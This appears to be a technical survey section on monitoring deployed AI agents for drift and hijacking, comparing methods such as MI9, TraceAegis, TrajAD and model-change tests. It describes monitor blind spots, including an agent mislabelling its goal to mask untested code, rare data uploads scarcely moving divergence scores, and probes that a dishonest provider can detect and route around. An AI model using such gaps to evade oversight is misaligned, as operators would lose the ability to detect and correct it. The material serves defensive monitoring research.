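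Whether to include the scaffold in the baseline depends on the purpose. To find instances that have changed, the monitor should compare each one with others under the same scaffold. To find out whether agents run enough tests, it should leave the scaffold out. Against the fleet average, instances under scaffold A have a ratio of 0.10/0.30 = 0.33 and those under scaffold B have a ratio of 1.67. If the baseline includes the scaffold, both ratios are 1.0 and no longer show scaffold A's low testing rate. Ash and colleagues make the same distinction for hospitals, where comparing teaching hospitals only with each other is legitimate but cannot show whether they meet the national standard.

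### Baselines for each goal

An agent's task is a natural thing to include, since the same agent will behave differently when it fixes a bug than when it writes documentation. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose *MI9*, a monitoring framework that keeps a separate baseline for each of an agent's goals. For each goal, MI9 records how often the agent uses each tool, which kinds of event occur and in what order. It then looks for changes in behaviour while the goal stays the same. For example, if a trading agent's stated goal is still "portfolio optimization" but the size of its positions has changed, MI9 would alert a human and limit the size of its positions until someone has reviewed the change.

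The method depends on who declares the goal, and in MI9 the agent itself may announce a new one. Suppose an instance under scaffold B still makes 80 code changes and 20 documentation edits in every 100 runs but now tests only 10% of its code changes, so it runs 10 tests in total. With correct labels, the expected number of tests is 50, and the ratio of actual to expected tests is 0.2. If the agent labels all its work as documentation, the expected number is 10 and the ratio is 1.0, which hides the drift completely.

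MI9 adopts a new baseline only if the declared change of goal fits both the agent's behaviour and the outside context, and it keeps monitoring for goal manipulation. The behaviour check would not help in this example, because a coding agent that rarely tests behaves, in this respect, like one that writes documentation. The outside context is more useful. If the task came from a list of reported bugs, for instance, the monitor can take the label from that list instead of from the agent. The monitor should also track how often each label appears, since a jump in documentation work from 20% to 100% is worth investigating.

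The test results for MI9 leave it unclear how well its drift detection works. The framework detected 99.8% of violations in 1,033 scenarios, but language models generated the scenarios and logs and judged the results. The figure also covers the whole framework, and drift detection is only one of its six parts.

Mislabelling can happen without deception. Two unconscious stroke patients in the same condition may be given different diagnoses on admission, one "stroke" and the other "syncope" (fainting). *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* uses this example to show how adjustment can increase bias, and bases its own model on blood tests and other routine measurements. Hospitals can also exploit the labels by "up-coding", which Ash and colleagues describe as recording patients' conditions so that they look sicker than they would elsewhere. This raises the hospital's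 expected number of deaths and improves its ratio. A coding agent does not choose the text of the original request or the part of the project it concerns, so these are more like blood tests than diagnoses.

### How finely to divide types

Every division of a type makes the baseline more specific but leaves less data for each part. A simple calculation shows when a division pays. Suppose two configurations have n runs each and true rates that differ by d. A shared baseline is wrong by d/2 for each, but has a variance of only σ²/2n. Separate baselines have no such error, but each has a variance of σ²/n. Separate baselines have the smaller mean squared error when

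d > √(2σ²/n)

With a run variance of 0.16, the difference has to exceed about 9 percentage points at 36 runs per configuration, or about 3 at 400 runs. Partial pooling makes the decision less abrupt by letting the two estimates separate gradually as the data accumulate.

Operators edit prompts often, so the monitor needs a rule for which edits create a new type. System prompts often contain the date or the user's name, and a monitor that compared the full text would create a new type every day. It should compare the template with those details removed. A new tool or permission usually justifies a new type because it changes what the agent can do. The effect of a wording change is harder to judge in advance, as Anthropic found when it limited the length of Claude Code's messages.

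An operator can measure the effect of an edit directly. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines drift between two versions of a system as

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

where g is the outcome that a version gives to request x, such as answering, refusing or passing it to a human. The operator estimates D as the share of a fixed set of requests on which the outcomes differ. For the coding agent, the outcome could be whether the run ended with a test.

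The formula treats each version's outcome on a task as fixed, but an agent may test its work in one run and not in the next. The operator should therefore also run the old version twice and count the tasks on which its outcome changes. Suppose it changes on 30 of 200 tasks. If the new version's outcome differs from the old version's on 33, the edit has had little visible effect on testing and the two can share a baseline. If it differs on 70, the new version needs its own. *RADE* acknowledges that the measure misses changes within an outcome, such as an answer that has become worse. It would also miss a new version that still runs a test after every task but runs a much weaker one.

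A new type's behaviour should not automatically become its baseline. If a prompt edit has damaged the agent, a baseline built from runs after the edit will include the damage, and every instance with the new prompt will look healthy. Someone should review the difference between the versions and decide whether it is acceptable before the monitor adopts the new baseline.

### Configurations with only one instance

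Some configurations have a single instance, such as when a customer writes its own system prompt. That instance has no close peers and, at first, no history. The operator can start from the regression's prediction for its model, scaffold and kind of work. Ge and colleagues tested this approach on 30 withheld pairs of model and scaffold. Before an agent had attempted any tasks, the predicted ability was about as accurate as an estimate based on 10 randomly chosen tasks. By about 40 tasks, the prediction no longer gave an advantage because the agent's own results outweighed it. The method works only if both the model and the scaffold appear elsewhere in the data, so it cannot help with a new scaffold.

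For new goals, MI9 likewise proposes borrowing a baseline from similar goals if there are any and otherwise starting with conservative thresholds. Until it has enough data, it can also fall back on general anomaly detection.

As the instance's own data accumulate, the baseline comes to describe that instance, including any fault it had from the start. In the invented fleet, the type's average counts as much as four runs, so after 36 runs it has only a tenth of the weight. The operator should therefore save the initial prediction and compare the first few dozen runs with it separately.

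Even that comparison may reveal little when configurations differ widely. For a new configuration in the invented fleet, the expected testing rate over 36 runs is 30%, with a standard deviation of 21 points. A new instance that never runs a test is only 1.4 standard deviations below the average, well within the range the monitor treats as normal. The operator would need a written requirement, such as a minimum testing rate for code changes, to recognise the problem.

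## Scoring live runs against the baseline

Once it has a baseline, the monitor scores each new run, or each week of runs, by how far the behaviour is from the expected values. Scores for single runs are suited to detecting incidents such as a hijacked task. Detecting drift usually requires scores over many runs, although a monitor can also count the single runs it flagged in a week and use that count as another measurement.

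### Distance from the peers

The simplest score compares one measurement with the same measurement across a peer group:

score = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here x is the instance's value and the median is the middle value of the group. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the middle value of the group's distances from that median. The factor 1.4826 puts the score on the same scale as standard deviations when the values follow a bell curve.

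Suppose nine instances under scaffold B end 10, 44, 46, 48, 49, 50, 52, 53 and 55% of a week's runs with a test. The median is 49 and the MAD is 3, so the first instance scores (10 − 49) / (1.4826 × 3) = −8.8. With the mean and ordinary standard deviation, it would score only −2.6, because its low value pulls down the mean and inflates the standard deviation. In a group of nine, no instance can be more than 2.67 ordinary standard deviations from the mean, so an alarm with a threshold of three would never trigger.

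If the instances receive different work, the monitor can apply the same formula to their ratios of observed to expected tests. Like any comparison with peers, the score misses changes that most instances share. It also fails for rare actions. If most instances never contact an unknown server, for example, the MAD is zero and the score is undefined. The score also stays normal when an instance still ends half its runs with a test but the test checks nothing.

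### Shares, times and costs

In MI9, Wang and colleagues use two other methods to compare an agent's behaviour with its baseline for its current goal. They use Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure of distance between two sets of action shares, for the frequency and order of events, and the Mann–Whitney test for continuous measurements such as response times and resource use.

Rare actions have little effect on the divergence, even when they are serious. Suppose an agent starts uploading files to an outside server, which it has never done before, and uploads make up one in 200 of its actions. If its other actions keep their usual proportions, the divergence is 0.0025 bits, about a twentieth of the value for the agent whose tests fell from 20% of its actions to 5%. A simple rule that flags new kinds of action would detect the uploads immediately. The divergence also ignores what an action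 was applied to, so reading a customer's records counts the same as reading a manual.

The Mann–Whitney test compares every recent run with every baseline run and counts how often the recent one is larger. Suppose five baseline runs cost $2.00, $2.40, $3.10, $3.90 and $5.00, and four recent runs cost $3.50, $4.40, $5.60 and $30. The recent run costs more in 17 of the 20 pairs, or 85%. If nothing had changed, a result at least this far from half would occur about 11% of the time, so the evidence is weak. The result would be the same if the last run had cost $6 instead of $30. A single extreme run therefore cannot cause an alarm, but the test misses an agent that occasionally wastes a lot of money. It also misses a change in spread alone, because if half the runs become much cheaper and half much more expensive, the recent runs still cost more in about half the pairs.

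Costs vary so much in normal use that extremes are often worth ignoring. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) reports seven runs of a financial research agent on the same 18 questions with an unchanged configuration. The total bill changed by up to 17% between paired runs, but a single question cost anywhere from 0.16 to 5.43 times what it had cost the run before. The agent's automatic improvement process accepted any change that cut the cost of one run by 5%, which is well within this variation. When asked about Amazon, the agent read the filing for the wrong fiscal period in six of the seven runs, so a baseline built from those runs would include that error as normal behaviour.

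MI9 applies its two comparisons over sliding windows, with thresholds that depend on past variation. It does not add the results together, and it passes them on as risk factors, not violations.

### Learning the order of the tools

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) scores the order of tool calls for agents that follow a set procedure. One of its test agents directs patients to hospital departments. The agent fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, asks a second tool which departments fit the patient's symptoms, and then gets a checklist from each department. TraceAegis records the tool calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools, so it needs no access to prompts or reasoning. It cannot record what happens inside a script that a tool runs, but Bühler and colleagues capture this by recording system calls.

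TraceAegis first uses normal traces to sort the tools into levels. Each tool starts at the earliest position it occupies in any trace, and the algorithm then adjusts the levels until they fit every trace. In the clinic, the keyword tool is on the first level, the recommendation tool on the second and the 18 department tools on the third. Tools on the same level can run in any order, so a patient may get the psychiatry checklist before or after the orthopaedics one.

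TraceAegis then cuts each trace into units that each pass through the levels once. A patient sent to both departments produces two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry. Finally, a language model writes a rule for each kind of unit. If patients with knee pain and patients with arm pain have both gone to orthopaedics, the rule accepts either symptom.

A new trace has to pass two checks. The structural check requires every unit to have occurred in the normal traces, so a trace fails if the agent consults a department before looking up any symptoms. If the trace passes, a language model checks its meaning by comparing the details with the rule. The trace fails this second check if, for example, the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

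Liu and colleagues tested the system on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Each scenario had 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces were malicious sequences that had not occurred before, and half were familiar sequences with the wrong meaning, such as back pain leading to psychiatry. The main result is the F1 score:

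F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the detection rate. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, F1 was 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing. (The paper's introduction gives similar figures but swaps the two scenarios.) The same model scored 0.850 and 0.842 when it judged the traces without the learned structure and rules.

Most of the benefit came from the structure. Removing the levels and units lowered F1 for the clinic to 0.756, while removing the rules lowered it only to 0.908. The check on meaning depends heavily on the language model. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis detected all 150 unfamiliar sequences in the purchasing scenario, but only 64 of the 150 familiar ones with the wrong meaning.

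### Results when abnormal runs are rare

F1 depends on the share of tested runs that are abnormal. The reported accuracy implies that the TraceAegis tests used about as many normal traces as abnormal ones, and that the false positive rate was about 3% for the clinic and 7% for purchasing. If only 2% of runs were abnormal, 37% of the same detector's alarms would be correct in the clinic and 21% in purchasing, and F1 would fall to 0.54 and 0.35.

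*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of such detectors, including TraceAegis. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the researchers' own detectors scored a hijacked run above a normal one about 88% of the time (an AUROC of 0.879), but when 2% of runs were hijacked, it raised about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

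### From fixed workflows to open-ended agents

Both TraceAegis scenarios involve short, fixed procedures. Normal traces averaged 4.7 tool calls in the clinic and 9.0 in purchasing. Liu and colleagues also tested the system at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 changes planted in the agent's path, including an attack that made it write its report before verifying its findings. But this agent also followed a fixed sequence of five stages, and the paper gives no false positive rate for the agent's normal runs.

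The method would lose most of its ability to detect drift in a coding agent. Such an agent reads a file, edits it, runs a test and goes back to reading. Because reading can come before or after editing and testing, the algorithm would put all three tools on one level, where any order is acceptable. Each unit would then be a single call, and the structural check would only show whether the agent had used that tool before.

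TraceAegis would also miss the coding agent that stops running tests. Under scaffold B, half of all normal runs end without a test, so that path is already in the baseline. For each run, the structural check determines only whether the path has occurred before, not how often. A monitor could measure drift by comparing each path's share of runs over a week with its share in the baseline.

New tools cause problems for other detectors too. Abbasi and colleagues found that the ranking of their detectors reversed once fewer than about half of the tool calls used tools seen in training. Hiding some of the tool names during training largely removed this effect. Changing the benchmark hurt performance more, as detectors trained on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic traces, did no better than chance on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions are meant to hijack agents.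 One of these detectors had reached an AUROC of 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. These were not the published systems, so the results do not show how much worse TraceAegis would perform. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a different detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that wrongly flagged 66.7% of benign data. It also notes that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario. TraceAegis derives its rules automatically, but someone still has to supply known-normal traces for each new kind of work.

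### Learning errors instead of normal behaviour

A detector can do without a separate baseline if it learns what errors look like. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model on about 60,000 trajectories, half of them faulty. They made the faulty ones by inserting an error at a known step of a good trajectory and having another model continue from there. The errors included flawed reasoning, wrong tool calls, pointless loops, and carrying on after the task was finished or had become impossible.

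Training raised TrajAD's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for normal and faulty runs) from 70.4% to 81.8%. The trained model identified the faulty step and roughly described the error in 53.8% of cases, up from 5.5%. Without simulated household tasks in its training data, TrajAD detected errors in those tasks almost as well as a version trained on them, but it identified the faulty step in only 38.3% of cases, compared with 52.5%.

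Because TrajAD has no baseline, it can flag an error that an instance has made since its first day, but it has no basis for flagging a changed habit that looks reasonable in each run. The errors in its tests were synthetic, so its accuracy on naturally occurring ones is unknown.

### Twelve measures in one number

Operators with hundreds of instances may want one number for each. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes the Agent Stability Index for systems in which several agents work together:

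ASI = 0.30C + 0.25T + 0.25I + 0.20B

C, T, I and B are each the average of three measures, scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. C covers the consistency of answers, reasoning and confidence. T covers the choice, order and parameters of tool calls. I covers agreement, handoffs and roles among the agents. B covers answer length, new kinds of error and human intervention. The first 20 interactions form the baseline. An alarm goes off if the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

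The fixed weights can let large changes go unnoticed. Suppose all twelve measures stand at 0.95, and then the order of tool calls changes so much that its measure falls to zero. That measure has a weight of 0.25/3, or about 0.083, so the index falls only to 0.87. If any two measures fell to zero, the index would still be at least 0.76, just above the alarm level. A decline in every measure from 0.95 to 0.74 would trigger the alarm, although each change would be far smaller. The paper gives no evidence that a small decline across all measures is more dangerous than the collapse of one.

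All of Rath's results come from simulation. He modelled 847 workflows on the characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models, and generated the labels for correct answers synthetically. In the simulation, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 87.3% in stable systems but 50.6% in drifting ones. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and don't measure how often real agents drift. The discussion section makes this unclear by referring to data from "enterprise applications in financial services". Some comparisons are also circular. Rath reports that systems with a low index need more human intervention, but human intervention is one of the twelve measures in the index.

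*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines a simpler composite score that, by default, gives a weight of 0.6 to broken rules and 0.4 to the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the agent's actions. If no rule requires tests, the agent whose tests fell from 20% to 5% of its actions would score 0.4 × 0.046 = 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some evidence from a real agent suggests that an average can hide a serious fault. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analysed reviewers' ratings of 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI agent. Their index averages nine aspects of an interview, such as latency, coherence and audio quality. After adjustment for differences between reviewers, the index rose by 0.53 standard deviations from March to August 2026. Over the same months, critical failures climbed to a peak of 6.3% of interviews before falling to 2.5%. Most of these failures were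 in audio-video synchronisation, which is only one of the nine aspects.

The ratings also depended on who assigned them. Two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the improvement over the entire period. If a language model scores the runs, its scores could likewise shift when its provider updates it. An operator who replaces the judge should therefore have the old and new judges score some of the same runs.

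A composite index is still useful as an overview if the monitor also scores each measure separately. Limeira and colleagues' results for security cameras show the drawback of separate scoring: flagging any single unusual measurement detected more attacks but also raised more false alarms.

### Comparing behaviour with the agent's purpose

The reference for a score can also be a written account of what the agent is for. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) calls this an intent profile. Unlike the profiles described so far, it contains no measurements of behaviour. A language model extracts it from the organisation's policies and the agent's role description and configuration. The profile sets out the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools and data, and what the agent must not do. If the sources conflict, the organisation's policies take priority.

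The researchers tested whether such a profile helps a monitor recognise hijacked runs in AgentDojo. They used 10,536 runs by four agents, and the attack succeeded in 2,480 of them. They gave three versions of the monitor the same trajectories but different information about the agent. The comparison also included AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that checks whether the agent's actions serve the user's request.

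| Information about the expected behaviour | AUROC | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the trajectory | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| Raw configuration | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% |
| Intent profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% |
| User's request (AlignmentCheck) | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% |

Information about the agent clearly helped, and a structured profile helped more than the raw configuration. But part of the gain may have little to do with the agent's purpose. The profile in this experiment also included limits on how far to trust tool output and rules about where an action's inputs should come from, which are directly relevant to planted instructions whatever the agent is for.

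Although the profile-based monitor had the best AUROC, it raised more false alarms than AlignmentCheck at the fixed threshold used for the last two columns. It flagged about 9% of the runs without a successful attack, while AlignmentCheck flagged about 1%. Copty and colleagues point out that the monitors' scores are not on the same scale and that the profile-based monitor does well at low false positive rates. An operator would therefore have to choose the monitor's threshold carefully.

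That choice may matter more than the choice of monitor. If 2% of runs were hijacked, about 61% of AlignmentCheck's alarms would be correct at the false positive rate in this experiment. Abbasi and colleagues also tested it on AgentDojo and found a similar AUROC, 0.930. But with an open model and the original rule, which flags a run if any step looks suspicious, fewer than 10% of its alarms would be correct. The two studies also used different normal runs. Only 97 of Copty and colleagues' runs involved no attack, so nearly all their "normal" runs were failed attacks. All their agents ran on GPT-4o, an old model.

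For drift, an intent profile is most useful when an agent takes on work outside its role.

### What an investigator can see

An alarm is more useful if it shows where to look. A peer score shows which measurement changed and in which direction. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a single number, but the monitor can split it by action. Of the 0.046 bits for the agent with fewer tests, tests contribute 0.035, edits contribute 0.011 and reads contribute nothing, so an investigator would start with the tests. The monitor can also split a composite index into its parts if it stores them.

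TraceAegis identifies the unfamiliar unit or the failed condition, and an investigator can compare either with the normal traces. Explanations from a language model such as TrajAD need more caution. TrajAD points to a particular step, but even on familiar kinds of task it correctly identifies and describes the error only about half the time.

The table shows each score for an instance under scaffold B whose share of runs ending with a test has fallen from 50% to 10%.

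| Score | What the investigator would see |
|---|---|
| Distance from peers | A testing rate of 10%, compared with about 50% for the peers |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | A change in action shares, traceable to the tests |
| Mann–Whitney test | Perhaps shorter or cheaper runs, with no reason given |
| TraceAegis | No alarm, because ending without a test is a known path |
| TrajAD | An alarm only if it judges the missing test to be an error |
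| Agent Stability Index | No alarm, even if tool choice and tool order both collapse |
| Intent profile | An alarm only if the profile requires tests |

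## Using fixed tests to find whether the model itself has changed

Every score in that table comes from the instance's own work, so a change in the work can distort the score if the baseline does not allow for it. A probe avoids this problem because it is a fixed input or task that the monitor gives repeatedly. Because x stays constant, a lasting change in the responses means that P(y|x) has changed.

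In an earlier example, the testing rates of two instances both fell to 20%, one because the instance had moved to documentation work and the other because it had stopped testing most of its code changes. Suppose the monitor gives each instance the same 100 probe tasks, made up of 80 code changes and 20 documentation edits. The first instance will end about 50 of them with a test, as it always did, and the second about 20. The monitor can therefore distinguish the two without a regression or labels for live work.

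Probes show only the behaviour they elicit. A probe sent straight to the model tests the model and the servers that run it, but not the instance's system prompt, tools or memory. A probe sent through the scaffold also covers the prompt and tools, but if it runs in a fresh session, it misses whatever the instance has accumulated over weeks of work.

### Comparing two samples of answers

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt, so two differing answers don't prove that the model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares two samples of answers to the same prompts, each sent several times. One sample comes from an endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a model) and the other from a reference. The reference can be a copy of the published weights if the model is open, or the same endpoint at an earlier date if it is closed.

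The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are, which statisticians call a kernel. The one that worked best counts the positions at which both answers have the same token, a token being a word or part of a word. From these similarities the tester calculates the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, b and b′ are two answers from the endpoint, k is the similarity and E is the average over all pairs. If both samples come from the same distribution, mixed pairs (one answer from each sample) agree about as often as pairs within a sample, and the discrepancy is close to zero. If pairs of reference answers agree at 40% of positions, pairs from the endpoint at 48% and mixed pairs at 36%, the discrepancy is 0.40 + 0.48 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.16.

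To check whether chance could explain a value of 0.16, the tester can pool all the answers, then randomly split them into two groups and recalculate the value, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these splits give a value of at least 0.16, the endpoint fails the test.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models with a watermark or lower-precision weights. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected fine-tuning on code more than half the time, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. Detecting changes unrelated to the prompts is useful because people monitoring a model cannot know in advance which part of its behaviour somebody will alter.

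In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. One endpoint, from the provider Fireworks, passed with Wikipedia prompts but failed with coding prompts, so a pass applies only to the prompts used. The size of the discrepancy was only moderately related to the difference in coding accuracy (R² = 0.39), so a failed test does not mean that the model has become worse.

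### Testing with a single token

Running this test hourly on one endpoint would cost about $146 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that would cost 14 cents. It sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with log probabilities. Before a model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. These contain much more information than the token itself.

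The log probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, because the arithmetic depends slightly on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. The method therefore averages them over several requests in each period and calculates

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods, and n is the number of different tokens returned. If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10, S is (0.12 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.11. Random shuffling again shows how unusual that value is.

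To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, some with a single step of fine-tuning. Log-probability tracking reached an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing and 0.878 for a repeated quiz of 100 algebra questions. The margin over the quiz is within the statistical uncertainty, so the stronger argument against the quiz is its cost, $332 a year. The largest of the five models had 8 billion parameters, and it is unknown how well the method detects changes in far larger commercial models.

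Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. At a false positive rate of 5%, hourly tests would raise about one false alarm per endpoint per day, so they instead compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the next and reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

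Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 detected changes were real. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, because the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. The number of missed changes is also unknown. The rule is better at detecting sudden changes than gradual ones, since a change spread over several weeks might never make two adjacent days differ enough to be detected.

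The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens per request to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which makes each request more expensive.

### Prompts with two equally likely answers

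The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the output tokens. It relies on how models behave at a temperature of zero, the setting at which they pick the most probable token instead of sampling at random. A model at this setting nearly always gives the same first token for a given prompt. But if two tokens are almost exactly tied, tiny numerical fluctuations decide between them, and the output alternates. Even a slight change to the model's weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

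The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, a small change to the model becomes almost impossible to detect with an ordinary prompt and extremely easy to detect with a tied one. A tester can find tied prompts without any knowledge of the model by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer.

Monitoring uses five such prompts and takes three new samples for each. One prompt would not be enough, because an unchanged model that splits evenly between two tokens gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in 1,000.

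The table compares what each method requires. The first two AUROC values come from the five-model test described above. The third comes from a test on nine models, in which Model Equality Testing at temperature zero reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

| Method | What the tester needs | Hourly monitoring for a year | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | The text of the answers | $146 | 0.670 |
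| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of the first token | $0.14 | 0.915 |
| Tied prompts | The first token, at the lowest temperature | $2.20 | 0.90 |

Other methods design their probes from the weights, so they work only for models whose weights the tester has.

Tied prompts were available on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints tested. They are specific to a model, so after a legitimate upgrade the tester has to search for new ones. In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, showing that on January 29 the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. None of the 37 earlier detections had evidence this good, but the other seven changes in this trial have no direct confirmation.

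### Harmless changes and long conversations

A test that detects one step of fine-tuning may also detect a change of graphics processor. Chauvin and colleagues want to know about both, because either can make research hard to reproduce. A company with 1,000 coding agents may not want to investigate every hardware change. For such cases, Chauvin and colleagues suggest using the cheap test to trigger a fuller one.

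Some tests instead try to ignore legitimate differences. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different base model in 78% of trials but the same model at a slightly different temperature in only 8%. *API-TAIL* (2026) first corrects for a shift that affects all the answers, such as a temperature setting, and then counts individual answers that remain improbable. This helps detect a provider that sends only some requests to another model. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows, because the researchers expect those answers to stay the same when the system prompt, settings or servers change. Ignoring such changes makes these tests less useful for detecting drift, since a changed system prompt or setting may be what the operator needs to find.

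The length of the conversation can also cause false alarms. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, asked nine models the same probe questions in new conversations and at the fifth turn of existing ones. When asked for a random digit, Gemma-3-27B answered 3 in 94% of new conversations but 7 in 77% of the longer ones. When the reference answers came from new conversations, Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected all nine models, in 55 to 100% of repetitions. A monitor that inserts probes into a coding agent's long session could make the same mistake.

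Tian's solution is to give the reference model the same history. For each reply under test, the tester sends the conversation so far to the official endpoint several times and ranks the reply among the results. If both endpoints serve the same model with the same settings, every rank is equally likely. In tests on two closed models, the method had a false positive rate of 5.6% and detected 81% of substitutions after four replies.

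Tian also found that a simple classifier could recognise several common kinds of probe 98% of the time, while misclassifying 1% of ordinary requests as probes. A dishonest provider could therefore send the probes to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Factual questions like those in *KBF* were much harder to recognise. The risk is smaller for an operator monitoring for accidental drift, but probes that resemble ordinary work are still better because they test the behaviour that matters.

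### Testing a model inside its scaffold

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents LIDAR, which identifies the model behind a coding agent from how the agent carries out small programming tasks. The tester controls the scaffold, files and tools, and only the model runs elsewhere.

LIDAR uses three pairs of tasks. Each pair has a standard version and one in which a single condition differs.

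- The verification pair asks the agent to fix a function that mishandles blank text. The second version also tells it to run the tests before finishing.
- The recovery pair asks it to run the tests, fix a function and confirm that the tests pass. In the second version, the first test run fails with a temporary error.
- The conflict pair asks it to change how a program cleans up usernames, without editing the tests. In the second version, one of the tests contradicts the instructions.

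The six runs form one sample, which LIDAR converts into 272 measurements. Of these, 144 describe individual runs, for example whether the agent left its last edit untested, or whether it looked for the cause of the temporary error before retrying. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations, across the six runs, of quantities such as how often the agent repeated an action.

To identify the model, LIDAR compares the sample with 15 earlier samples from each known model. It measures distance by

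d² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

where x is the new sample, m is a point based on a reference sample and Σ describes how much the measurements normally vary, and vary together, within one model. With a single measurement, the formula reduces to the squared difference divided by the variance. A difference of 2 therefore counts as 4 if the standard deviation is 1, but only as 1 if it is 2. The model whose references fit best is the answer.

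The study covered 24 models from eight families under three scaffolds, with separate references for each scaffold. LIDAR identified the right model for 91.39% of samples under OpenCode, 96.30% under mini-swe-agent and 98.89% under OpenHands. Model Equality Testing, adapted to the same scaffolds, reached 67 to 81%. The researchers chose LIDAR's measurements and settings with OpenCode and OpenHands, then applied them unchanged to mini-swe-agent, so the result there suggests that the method was not simply tuned to the first two scaffolds.

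These figures assume that the true model is on the list. In a harder test, the list held only 16 of the models, and LIDAR could answer "unknown". It correctly named 71 to 76% of the samples from listed models and wrongly matched 12 to 15% of the samples from unlisted models to a listed one. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share it named correctly and the share of unlisted samples it rejected, was about 80%. The final test included only four unlisted models, so a single one that resembled a listed model could have caused most of the wrong matches.

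Building the references also takes many agent runs. Fifteen samples require 90 runs for each model under each scaffold. If every prompt version needed its own references, the invented fleet's 50 configurations would take 4,500 runs. Using nine samples per model would cut the number of runs by two-fifths and lower accuracy by only about one percentage point.

AgentTrace, the method by Zhao and colleagues that identifies a model from how it repairs failed tool calls, requires less testing. It identified which of six models was in use with 92.8% accuracy from ten of its awkward strings, and with 65.2% accuracy from one. But it depends on the scaffold staying the same. The scaffold must reject malformed tool calls, return a useful error message and let the model try again. If an update removed invisible characters before the tool received them, many of the failures would disappear, and the monitor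 could report a new model when only the scaffold had changed.

### What identification proves about drift

LIDAR tests which parts of its method matter by removing some of them. The table shows the share of correct identifications, averaged over OpenCode and OpenHands.

| Version of LIDAR | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Complete | 95.1% |
| Only averages and standard deviations | 93.5% |
| Only measurements of particular runs | 87.1% |
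| Without the verification pair | 92.4% |
| Without the recovery pair | 91.7% |
| Without the conflict pair | 88.2% |
| Only the standard version of each task | 87.9% |
| Only the altered version of each task | 90.6% |

Averages and standard deviations alone do nearly as well as the complete set, which is encouraging for monitors that keep only summary counts. The last two rows are weaker evidence about the value of pairing than they seem, because dropping one version of each task also halves the number of runs.

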